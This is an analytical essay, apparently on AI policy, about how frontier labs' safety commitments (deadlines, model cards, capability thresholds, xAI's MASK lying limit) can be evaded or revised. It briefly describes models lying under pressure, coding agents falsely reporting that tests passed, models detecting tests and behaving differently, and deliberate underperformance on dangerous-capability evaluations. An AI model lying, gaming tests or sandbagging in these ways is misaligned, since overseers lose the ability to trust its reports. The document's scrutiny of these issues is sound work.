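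The framework that xAI published on 20 August 2025 was 102 days late counting from 10 May, or 92 counting from 20 May. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, says it came six months after a "self-imposed deadline". Six months is correct for the Seoul deadline, but xAI's own deadline was three months later.

xAI also didn't specify what the updated version had to contain. The August framework filled in some blanks, including a limit on how often a model may lie and a rule that it must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. However, it dropped the draft's table of thresholds for six tests of dangerous knowledge and skill. AI Lab Watch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, considers this the biggest difference between the two. The wording was also weaker in places. In February xAI wrote that it "would"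 shut down a dangerous system, but in August it wrote that it "may". A weaker document can meet a deadline for "an updated version" just as a stronger one can.

xAI named no place of publication either. According to AI Lab Watch, it released a safety report on its Grok 4 model at about the same time as the framework. On 29 August, TIME was still reporting that no such report existed. If xAI had said in advance where its safety reports would appear, a journalist could have checked in a minute.

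### Anthropic's three days

Anthropic's three-day overrun in 2024 is a much smaller miss, and the public knows about it only because Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and published the result. Besides the late tests, it reported three other shortfalls:

- It replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy with others, although on one reading of the policy it had to amend the policy first.
- Some tests left out basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts.
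- In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin in its policy, a sixfold buffer in scale. It relied on rough predictions because it had no technique that could measure the margin with confidence.

Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. It concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and a better process for tracking compliance. The late tests are the only shortfall whose size an outsider can measure, because only they had a due date.

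Even that date was uncertain, since Anthropic acknowledged that its definition of the interval was ambiguous. If a round of testing takes three weeks, measuring three months from the end of one round to the start of the next lets the next round finish three weeks later than measuring from one finish to the next. That difference is much longer than three days. To its credit, Anthropic didn't use the ambiguity as an excuse.

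Anthropic clarified the definition when it doubled the interval to six months. Its worry about rushed testing is reasonable, because a hurried test can miss what a model can do and give false reassurance, which is worse than a good test three days late. The tests that left out basic methods suggest this danger was real.

But doubling the interval is a large response to an overrun of about 3%. Calendar-based testing is meant to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools, and these could now go unnoticed for twice as long. Staff who start late will also rush at the end of six months. Anthropic could instead have kept the three-month interval and allowed itself one extension of up to 14 days, provided that it published a notice before the due date, which would have more than covered the delay.

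Approximate intervals are worse than long but exact ones. In version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, Anthropic promises to commission a third-party review of its procedural compliance "on approximately an annual basis". If fourteen months pass without one, Anthropic can say that fourteen months is approximately a year.

### Deadlines tied to a release

Many safety duties fall due when a company releases a model. The best known is the duty to publish a model card, also called a system card, which describes what the model can do and how the company tested it. Google had promised three times to publish this kind of information: at the White House in July 2023, under a G7 code of conduct that October, and at Seoul. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes the relevant passages, none of which specifies a number of days.

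Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on 25 March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April it told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, said the model was an experimental release. Google said such releases were meant to let people try the model in a limited way, collect their feedback and improve it. It said it would publish the card when it launched the production version.

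On 16 April, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and a model card with it. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* describes the preview as essentially the same model as the experimental version. Google added details of specific safety tests on 28 April. Whether the card was late depends entirely on the clock start:

| Clock start | Date | Verdict on the model card |
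|---|---|---|
| The public could first use the model | 25 March 2025 | 22 days late |
| Google released the preview | 16 April 2025 | On time |
| Google launched the final version | After April 2025 | Early |

In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. In the letter, PauseAI (2025) argued that calling a publicly accessible model "experimental" did not remove the company's obligations. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments, and had already told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged was "inaccurate".

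The parliamentarians have the better of the argument about what counts as a release. Google's reasoning would suit a trial with a few hundred testers, whose feedback might change the model enough to make an early card misleading. But within days of the first release, Google had given the model to all of its free users, of whom there were hundreds of millions. The case for a missed deadline is weaker. Google had promised to report on its models without promising to do so on the day of release, and PauseAI's background document accuses it only of violating the "spirit" of the commitment to assess risks before deployment. (PauseAI makes a firmer accusation about Google's failure to disclose whether governments had tested the model. Google later told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, but only after the March release.)

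Other companies have also released products without a safety report. OpenAI released Deep Research, its research tool, in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. It published no report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

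A company can also dispute whether a model is new. In its safety framework, Google promises fresh evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had done further safety tests before the launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on that model all along. If so, the public used Gemini 3.1 Pro for a week while Google cited its evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro.

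The letter's signatories asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible and to set a timeline for its reports. A drafter could combine the two:

> Google will publish a model card no later than the moment anyone other than its staff and contracted testers can first use a model, whatever the model's label or product name. If Google changes a model that already has a card, it will publish either a new card or a signed notice that the existing one still applies. A trial with fewer than 1,000 users may run for up to 30 days without a card.

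The signed notice is there because companies adjust their models often, and a full card for every small change would waste time. It would also have required someone at Google to sign a statement about Deep Think on 12 February. The main drawback is that unfinished paperwork can delay a launch. A company that finds this intolerable can allow itself 14 days after first public access, and outsiders could still tell when the 14 days had run out.

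### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over the next four years. Compute is the computing power a company uses to train and run its models.

The four years end in July 2027, so the pledge has not yet fallen due. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and complained that it had sometimes struggled for compute. These events make it less likely that OpenAI will keep the pledge, but they don't establish a miss. At an even pace, the team would have received about 4 of the 20 percentage points by the time it was dissolved. But OpenAI had set no interim date, so it could have provided almost nothing in the first year and still claimed that it would deliver the rest by 2027. It could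 also count safety research by its other teams, because it had pledged the compute to a problem as much as to a particular team.

OpenAI also did not publish how much compute it had secured by July 2023, or whether that total included chips it had ordered but not received, so nobody outside the company can work out what a fifth of it would be. The words "to date" fixed the amount while the company kept growing. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, a fifth of its 2023 level would be about a quarter of 1% of its 2027 level, so it could keep the pledge in full using very little of its computing power.

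OpenAI could have stated the total in hours of use of a named type of chip, and promised to provide at least a quarter of the pledged amount each year, with the first quarter due by July 2024. If the total was a trade secret, an auditor could have checked the figures and published only the percentage provided. The public would then have known in July 2024, three years before the final date, whether OpenAI had met its first target.

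### Clocks that only the company can start

A determination clause makes a duty begin only when the company itself concludes that some condition holds. Anthropic's policy has one for models used internally, which requires the company to publish an analysis "within 30 days of determining" that such a model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of any model it has already publicly analysed.

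The 30-day limit is precise, but it starts only when Anthropic concludes internally that a model poses much greater risks, and Anthropic has no deadline for reaching that conclusion. Suppose it starts using a model on 1 March and reaches the conclusion on 1 September. The analysis is then due on 1 October, seven months after the model went into use. If Anthropic doesn't reach that conclusion, the analysis is never due.

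This can happen in good faith. A company can't analyse a danger it hasn't noticed, and staff may need months to understand a new model. But the clause gives them a reason not to write the conclusion down, and outsiders can't tell whether the company is investigating slowly or avoiding a finding. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had developed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. To check whether Anthropic met the 30-day duty for that model, outsiders would need to know when it made its determination, and the policy doesn't require it to publish that date.

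The remedy is an outside limit, a second deadline that runs from an event the company can't postpone by thinking about it. If *D* is the date of the determination and *U* is the date when staff first use the model, the due date becomes

the earlier of *D* + 30 days and *U* + 60 days.

In the example, the analysis would be due on 30 April whatever Anthropic had concluded. If it had reached no conclusion by then, it could publish a statement, signed by a named officer, that it had not found significantly greater risks. This requirement would create extra work even when a model is harmless, so a drafter might limit it to models that score above the company's previous best on a chosen set of tests. The company should also have to record *U* in a log that a reviewer can inspect, since outsiders can't see when internal use begins.

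Anthropic has a partial safeguard of this kind for its regular Risk Reports. They must cover any internal model that Anthropic determines poses significantly greater risks, including "at a minimum" any model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Whether a model is doing such research is still partly a judgement, but it is easier to observe than how much risk the model poses.

### When the next Risk Report is due

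Anthropic's promise of a Risk Report "every 3-6 months" states the duty clearly, but the due date takes some care to work out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first in the series, came out in February under the policy that took effect on 24 February. If Anthropic published it that day, the second was due by 24 August, and Anthropic met the deadline ten days early by publishing on 14 August.

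Each report also has a coverage date, the day up to which it describes Anthropic's models, and this can be at most 30 days before publication. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the August report's coverage date as 15 July, exactly 30 days earlier. The latest due date for the third report depends on where the count begins:

| Way of counting six months | Latest publication date |
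|---|---|
| From one publication to the next | 14 February 2027 |
| From the last coverage date to the next publication | 15 January 2027 |
| From one coverage date to the next, plus 30 days to publish | 14 February 2027 |

The first method is the natural reading, because the promise is to publish. It gives the same date as the third only because Anthropic used all 30 days in August. If the coverage date had been 4 August, the third method would have given 6 March.

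On the natural reading, Anthropic's latest complete public account of its models could be seven months out of date by 14 February 2027, since it would cover them only up to 15 July 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that even the August report's one-month lag now seems like quite a while. Anthropic promises separate analyses of important new models between reports, but for internal models these depend on the determination clause.

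The lower limit of three months serves no obvious purpose. Read literally, it would put Anthropic in breach for publishing a report ten weeks after the last one. Counting each deadline from the last publication also lets the schedule drift. If Anthropic published every report a month late, the fourth would arrive four months behind the original schedule, although no report would be more than a month overdue.

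Fixed dates avoid both problems:

> Anthropic will publish a Risk Report on its Responsible Scaling Policy page by 14 February and 14 August each year, with a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. Publishing early or late does not change any later due date. If no report is on that page at 23:59 UTC on the due date, Anthropic has missed the deadline.

Anthropic would lose some freedom to time a report around a major launch. It could still publish an extra one whenever it liked.

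## Defining a threshold whose crossing can be settled

Everyone can see a date pass. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, and somebody has to find that out.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred, to make a weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19. A direct test would require making the weapon, so companies use proxies that they can measure safely and hope will track the danger, such as quizzes on laboratory methods or sets of research tasks.

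A proxy test can fail to settle whether a model has crossed the threshold, whatever the result. A model may do badly because the testers prompted it poorly, or because it detected the test and behaved differently. A model that does well may answer textbook biology questions correctly but still be little help to someone whose cultures keep dying. Anthropic's quick biology tests didn't settle the question either way in early 2026.

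A drafter therefore has to define both the danger and the result that will count as crossing the threshold, though it is tempting to define only the danger.

### Three wordings of one threshold

Anthropic has had a lot of trouble with its threshold for automated AI research. The danger is an AI system that could do or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers in fields where fast progress could upset the balance of power between countries. The policy's examples are energy, robotics, weapons and AI. Anthropic looks only at AI research for now, because models are probably strongest there and because faster progress in AI could quickly lead to the other dangers.

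In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the threshold depended on the company deciding that one of its models could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Readers noticed that this could mean either that AI capabilities as a whole would improve twice as fast or that researchers would get twice as much done. Five weeks later, *Version 3.1* (2026) specified the first meaning.

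The two readings differ greatly. Gains in AI multiply from year to year, so doubling the rate of progress means squaring a year's gain. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, a developer uses three times as much compute and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Together that is a 9-fold gain. At double the rate, the developer would make two years' gains in one year, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

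If compute still grew only 3-fold, better algorithms would have to supply the other factor of 27. That is 3 × 3 × 3, or three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes a similar calculation a step further. Researchers need compute for their experiments as well as their own labour. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to

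√(labour × experiment compute),

so with the same compute, tripling the speed takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten, because researchers who move faster also use up the easy ideas sooner, and calls it very uncertain. Even so, one reading of the February sentence put the threshold at a doubling of researchers' productivity, while the other put it at something like a tenfold increase.

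Anthropic changed the wording again in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

| | 3.0 (February) | 3.1 (April) | 3.4 (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must happen | A model could fit two years of progress into one | Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress | Same as April |
| Compared with | Progress in 2018–2024 | The rate expected without significant help from AI | That rate, and also the fastest rate seen over at least three model generations without such help |
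| If the trend continues | Not mentioned | It could lead to even greater acceleration | It seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration |

Both later versions also require that automation, rather than extra staff or compute, could plausibly account for much of the doubling. They add a second way for models to cross the threshold, which is being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

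The July change excludes cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing. If progress would have fallen to half its old speed without AI tools, but the tools kept it level, AI has doubled the rate compared with what would otherwise have happened. This satisfies the April comparison, although nothing has sped up. Anthropic decided that it shouldn't count, because the company wants to catch the start of AI improving itself faster and faster. The new comparison is also easier to check, because a company can look up its past progress but can't observe how fast its staff would progress today without AI tools.

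However, Anthropic kept the old comparison and now requires both, so the change could only make the threshold harder to reach. It acknowledged in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

By July the policy described fairly well what would have to be true, but an outsider could make little use of this because the figures for both comparisons were available only inside Anthropic.

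### "Less than two" and "roughly two"

Anthropic's internal evidence was not very good either. By February 2026 its models had reached the top of most of its tests of research ability. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company then relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to find that it was below the threshold. METR (2026) agreed with the finding but thought the report did not adequately support it. The survey was small and its questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

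In August, Anthropic wrote that it was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". It was less sure in the private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

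METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are true of 1.97, but only "less than two" shows that Anthropic is on the safe side of the line.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. This falls well short of an accusation. As Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out, most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. (METR had reviewed the report's section on misalignment separately, in October.)

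On the same day, METR published a study of what had happened since. Its staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

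Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main numbers. METR used an index of Anthropic's that combines scores from many tests:

- The main estimate was that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

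METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. If progress has exactly doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be running at 1.2 times its old rate, and the current rate would be about 1.7 times that (2 ÷ 1.2). By this simple arithmetic, Anthropic would have doubled its own past rate but not the rate it would have without AI, and version 3.4 requires both. Assuming that progress would slow down without AI gives a higher figure.

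Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the unredacted version, read the published report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That is a reasonable reading of "about twice as fast". But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. An outsider on 6 November had estimates both above and below two, and could not check the evidence that might have narrowed the range.

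### Crossing a threshold by expecting to

Four days later Anthropic announced the answer in its S-1, the document in which a US company describes its business and risks to investors before selling shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that it had failed to notice one in the past and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and on "what we expect from future models", rather than on anything it had observed in current ones.

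One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

It makes sense for the threshold to include expected acceleration, because test results only show how fast research was going when staff were building the tested models. A company that waits for the results may respond too late. But Anthropic's policy doesn't attach a date or a probability to "expect". Under a literal reading, a company that expects its progress to double in 2040 has already met the threshold, while a company that sees a 45% chance of doubling by next summer can say that it doesn't expect it. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind,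 how much acceleration it expected or when. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing forecasts for future models, among other material.

In one sense, an outsider could conclude on 10 November that Anthropic had met the threshold. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has met it "if we determine" that one of the two routes applies, so its announcement settled the matter. By the same logic, it had not met the threshold the day before it made the determination, whatever METR had measured. This determination clause, like the one for internal models, lets a company settle whether it has crossed the threshold while telling outsiders very little about its research.

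Outsiders might also have waited much longer to hear, because the policy requires Anthropic to discuss its thresholds in its Risk Reports, and on the natural reading the next one is due by 14 February 2027. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

It is unclear what the finding obliges Anthropic to do. A heavily redacted Risk Report needs outside review if it covers a "highly capable" model, and a model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that "it crosses the threshold". But the finding was about the company's pace and its future models, and Anthropic had just written that its newest released model hadn't crossed the threshold. On a literal reading, the company has met the threshold but none of its models has, so the review isn't required yet. Anthropic may not intend this, and it told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".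 A drafter can prevent this problem by tying the duty to what the threshold measures. If the threshold measures a company's pace, the duty should begin when the company reaches that pace.

### xAI's limit on lying

A numerical limit seems like the obvious way to make a crossing clear. In its August 2025 framework, xAI set a limit of 50% dishonest answers on MASK, a benchmark that separates lying from being wrong. MASK first uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else. An answer that contradicts the belief counts as a lie.

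The limit is lenient as a safety standard, since a model that lied 49 times in 100 would pass. But it looks excellent for checking compliance, because anyone can compare a published score with 50.

xAI then released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software, with a reported dishonesty rate of 71.9%. No plausible measurement error could bring that below 50%, so the argument moved to scope, and to whether the limit covered a specialised coding model at all.

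There is a case for an exemption, since a benchmark that pressures a general assistant into false statements may not reveal much about a tool that mostly edits code. But people who leave a coding model to work unattended rely on its account of what it did, and a false report that all the tests passed can do damage. Either way, xAI could have avoided the dispute by listing any exempt models in the framework, because an exemption that a company claims only after seeing the score looks like an excuse even when it has merit.

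The text also has to define how the rate is calculated. Suppose a model lies on 490 of 1,000 questions, answers honestly on 310 and avoids the other 200. It lied on 49% of all the questions, but on 61% of those where it took a position. A company could truthfully publish either figure as a dishonesty rate, but only the first is under the limit.

### A score of 49%

A later xAI model reportedly scored about 49%. Here the measurement error matters. If the score came from 1,000 questions (a round number for illustration), the usual margin of error at 95% confidence is

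1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.031,

or about 3 percentage points. The interval runs from about 46% to 52%, so the model's true rate could be on either side of the limit. The true rate here means the rate the model would show on an unlimited supply of similar questions.

A drafter can choose to judge the result by the point estimate alone. A measured rate of 49% then passes without further calculation. But a model with a true rate of 51% would also pass about one time in four by luck. If the company tested three slightly different versions of such a model, each on fresh questions, and kept the best result, its chance of a pass would be nearly 60%.

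If the upper end of the interval must be under the limit, a score of 49% on 1,000 questions fails, and a model would have to lie on no more than 469 of them to pass. Models only slightly under the limit would often fail this test. One with a true rate of 48% would fail about three times in four. A company that wants better odds can pay for a longer test. With about 9,600 questions, a score of 49% would just pass.

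Either rule gives a clear answer, but the threshold is ambiguous if a company publishes "50%" and chooses the rule only after it has a result.

Somebody also has to choose which version of the model to test and with what settings. Many models can answer at once or reason step by step first, and the two modes can get different scores. Developers also keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, and a hidden instruction to be honest might lower the score without any change to the model that customers build on. A commitment that settled all of this might read:

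> Before anyone outside xAI can use a model, an independent tester will run it on 1,000 new questions in the MASK format that xAI has not seen. The tester will use the version xAI is about to release, in every mode customers will have, with no added instructions. xAI will not release the model if it lies on 470 or more of the 1,000 questions in any mode. This applies to every model, including coding models. xAI will publish the counts on the day of release.

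The count of 470 already includes the margin of error, so nobody has to argue about statistics afterwards. xAI could not release a specialised model that does badly on the test, even if the model is harmless. Writing 1,000 good new questions for every release would also be expensive, so the tester could reasonably reuse a secret set for a few models at a time.

### Who bears the doubt

A fixed cut-off on a proxy works less well for AI research, where the danger is much harder to capture in one test. METR's figures show how much would depend on the details. If the threshold were an estimate of 2 on Anthropic's index, the company would have been just below it in October 2026, at 1.9, and well below it if the estimate had included other developers' models.

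A drafter can instead write a rule-out duty, under which the company must act unless it can show that the danger is absent. Anthropic would have had to act under such a duty, because METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't exclude a doubling. The company will also want better tests, since poor measurement brings the duty forward. If it had to act only once somebody proved the danger, poor measurement would delay the duty and the company would have little reason to improve it.

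Being unable to rule out a dangerous ability can change what a company does. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyberattack abilities. Anthropic's policy worked similarly from October 2024, when it replaced fixed tests with a requirement to make a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds.

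That experience also shows the weakness of a rule-out duty. As models improve, ruling out a danger gets harder even if the danger hasn't arrived, so the duty eventually applies to every model. Anthropic's old AI research threshold was approaching that point when the company abolished it in February 2026. A rule-out duty is therefore more likely to survive if it triggers a step the company can accept after a false alarm, such as an outside review or tighter monitoring. If the step is an indefinite pause, the company will face the pressure that Karnofsky described.

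An outside decider removes some of that pressure. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study, although it did accept free use of the models. METR found it "plausible" that Anthropic had crossed the threshold in July. That is a reasonable conclusion for a researcher, but it doesn't settle whether a duty has begun. Nobody had asked METR for a yes or no. An outside decider needs to be asked that question and given a rule for what happens if it can't tell.

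The least demanding remedy is to set a date by which the company must publish a finding, like the outside limit suggested for internal models. Anthropic could still have relied on its own judgement, but it would have had to publish that judgement and its reasons by a known date. This would leave a record that people could compare with later evidence, though it would not improve the judgement itself. Most companies could probably accept at least this requirement.

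### Tests that go stale

The usual objection to fixed tests is that they stop working as models improve. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. The Decoder reported that METR couldn't give a precise figure for a model as good as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, because only five of its 228 tasks would have taken a person 16 hours or more. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

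Anthropic gave similar reasons when it dropped fixed tests in 2024. It said that tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or signal danger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. Google DeepMind has also removed a numerical benchmark from its framework.

Companies can game fixed tests too. A developer could train a model on MASK's questions so that it stopped lying on those but lied just as much elsewhere. On a test of dangerous ability, the developer could put little effort into getting the model to perform well.

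Flexible definitions have not lasted any better than fixed tests. Anthropic gave up fixed tests well before it wrote its current threshold for AI research, yet it reworded that threshold twice in less than five months. People can see when a test has gone stale, because the scores bunch up near the maximum, but they may not notice for a long time that a judgement has gone wrong.

A drafter can also plan for the test's replacement, for example by having each test expire after 12 months. The company would have to name the next test before any new model had taken it, and run both tests on the same model to find the equivalent cut-off on the new one. If a test of dangerous ability expired without a replacement, or a model got nearly everything right, the company would treat the threshold as crossed until it had a better test. Secret questions and an outside tester would make the test harder to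 game, though neither would stop a determined company.

### Anthropic's threshold rewritten

These remedies work better together than separately. For AI research, a combined version might be:

> Twice a year, METR will estimate how fast Anthropic's models, released or not, have improved over the past 12 months, as a multiple of their rate of improvement from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic will give METR the data it needs, and METR will choose the method before it sees the data. Anthropic has reached the threshold if the upper end of METR's 95% interval is 2 or more. Anthropic will publish the estimate and the interval on its Responsible Scaling Policy page by 14 February and 14 August. If they are not there by 23:59 UTC on the due date, Anthropic has reached the threshold.

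With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, Anthropic would have reached this threshold in October 2026, and nobody would have had to interpret "expect" or "plausible". Anthropic could still keep the underlying evidence secret, since it would only have to publish the estimate and the interval.

The rewrite will produce a lot of false alarms. If future intervals are as wide in proportion as October's, any estimate above about 1.4 will count as crossing, so the real threshold is much lower than the 2 in the text. Anthropic could reasonably ask for a higher number or a narrower interval. The rewrite also ignores the cause of the acceleration, so Anthropic could reach the threshold just by buying far more compute. A drafter could let METR certify that AI was not responsible, but that would bring back some of the judgement the rewrite was supposed to remove.

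It also covers only the past, whereas Anthropic included expectation in order to look ahead. The low effective threshold partly compensates by giving an early warning. If that isn't enough, Anthropic could add a forecast with a number and a date, such as a 50% chance of reaching an estimate of 2 within the next 12 months. It would publish the probability each time, and a year later anyone could compare the forecast with what happened.

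## Revising a commitment without hiding the change

A company can also escape a well-drafted commitment, without technically breaking it, by rewriting it before the due date. The original commitment should then be judged "withdrawn before it fell due", but someone who reads only the current text won't know it existed.

Of the ways a company can escape a commitment, revision is the hardest to police. Anyone can spot vague wording by reading the document, but to spot a revision, a reader also needs the old version and has to compare the two, then work out whether the difference matters. Zhu found that companies' own accounts of their changes failed to clearly identify most of the material ones.

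These changes all date from 2025 (ASL stands for AI safety level):

| Company and subject | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, next safety level | Will "define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models" | Will reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards |
| Anthropic, theft by insiders | Controls against "most insider risk" | Controls against "basic insider risk" |
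| Google DeepMind, automated AI research | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, safety cases | "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models" | "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" |
| xAI, calling law enforcement | Would notify "immediately" | "may notify" |
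| OpenAI, releasing models | No release above "medium risk" | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

### The promise to define level 4

In its first policy, Anthropic expected that any rules it wrote for distant models would "almost certainly not stand the test of time". It therefore promised to write the rules one level at a time, and to finish writing the tests for each level before it trained a model at the level below.

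On 31 March 2025, in version 2.1, Anthropic "decided not to maintain" this promise. It said that dangerous abilities don't arrive in distinct levels, so tying the promised work to levels added needless complexity. Instead, it would review all its thresholds each time it moved to stronger safeguards. On 22 May, 52 days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 protections.

The same day, the AI newsletter Obsolete reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which redefined the levels as sets of safeguards rather than categories of model. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for level 4. Obsolete answered that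 the company had promised the tests as well as the thresholds, which the 2023 text confirms. Anthropic did say it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed level 4 protections, so it must have had some way of testing for this, but it hadn't set out the tests in advance.

Anthropic disclosed the change in the changelog at the back of the policy, where most people would not look. On its website, it summarised version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned the new promise but not the one it replaced. Obsolete later updated its article to say that a redline, a copy with every change marked, also discussed the change. However, Anthropic's page lists a redline for version 2.2 and none for version 2.1, so readers presumably found the disclosure in a reprinted changelog, not as a marked deletion.

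The verdict on whether Anthropic broke the promise is "undetermined", because Anthropic didn't record a date or two that it could easily have recorded. The duty came due when Anthropic kept training a model that had triggered the level 3 tests. If Opus 4 reached that point before 31 March, Anthropic missed the commitment. If it got there later, Anthropic withdrew the commitment before it fell due. The changelog doesn't show which happened. The spokesperson's answer suggests a third possibility, that the promise had lapsed in October 2024. A fourth possibility is that Anthropic had no level 3 model at all, since it described the level 3 protections as erring on the side of caution.

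The spokesperson also disputed that the company could update its policy at any time, since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose each change and the board must approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This process is a real check on who may change the policy, but it imposes no waiting period, so Anthropic could rely on a change the same day the board approved it.

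### A footnote about insiders

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic changed a footnote in the security standard the model would have to meet. In the old footnote (version 2.1), Anthropic promised controls against most insider risk, with an exception only for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote (version 2.2) excludes all "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

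In a footnote, Anthropic defined "sophisticated" to include anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. An employee with no special skill therefore counts as sophisticated if their job involves the weights. The main text lists "internal employees" among the groups that Anthropic must be highly protected against, so a reader who skips the footnote will think the standard covers all employees.

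Anthropic handled the disclosure better this time. It published a redline, described the change on its website and gave reasons. It believed the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and that these people were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to steal it. It also believed that few employees could steal a model. For models that automate AI research, it worried about sabotage by the models themselves, which doesn't depend on theft.

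These are respectable arguments, but they have gaps. The standard still covered organised crime groups, and a common way for such a group to get in is to take over an employee's account. Anthropic also didn't say how many employees had the access that now put them outside the standard. The change was as minor as Anthropic said if only a handful had it, but large if most of the technical staff did.

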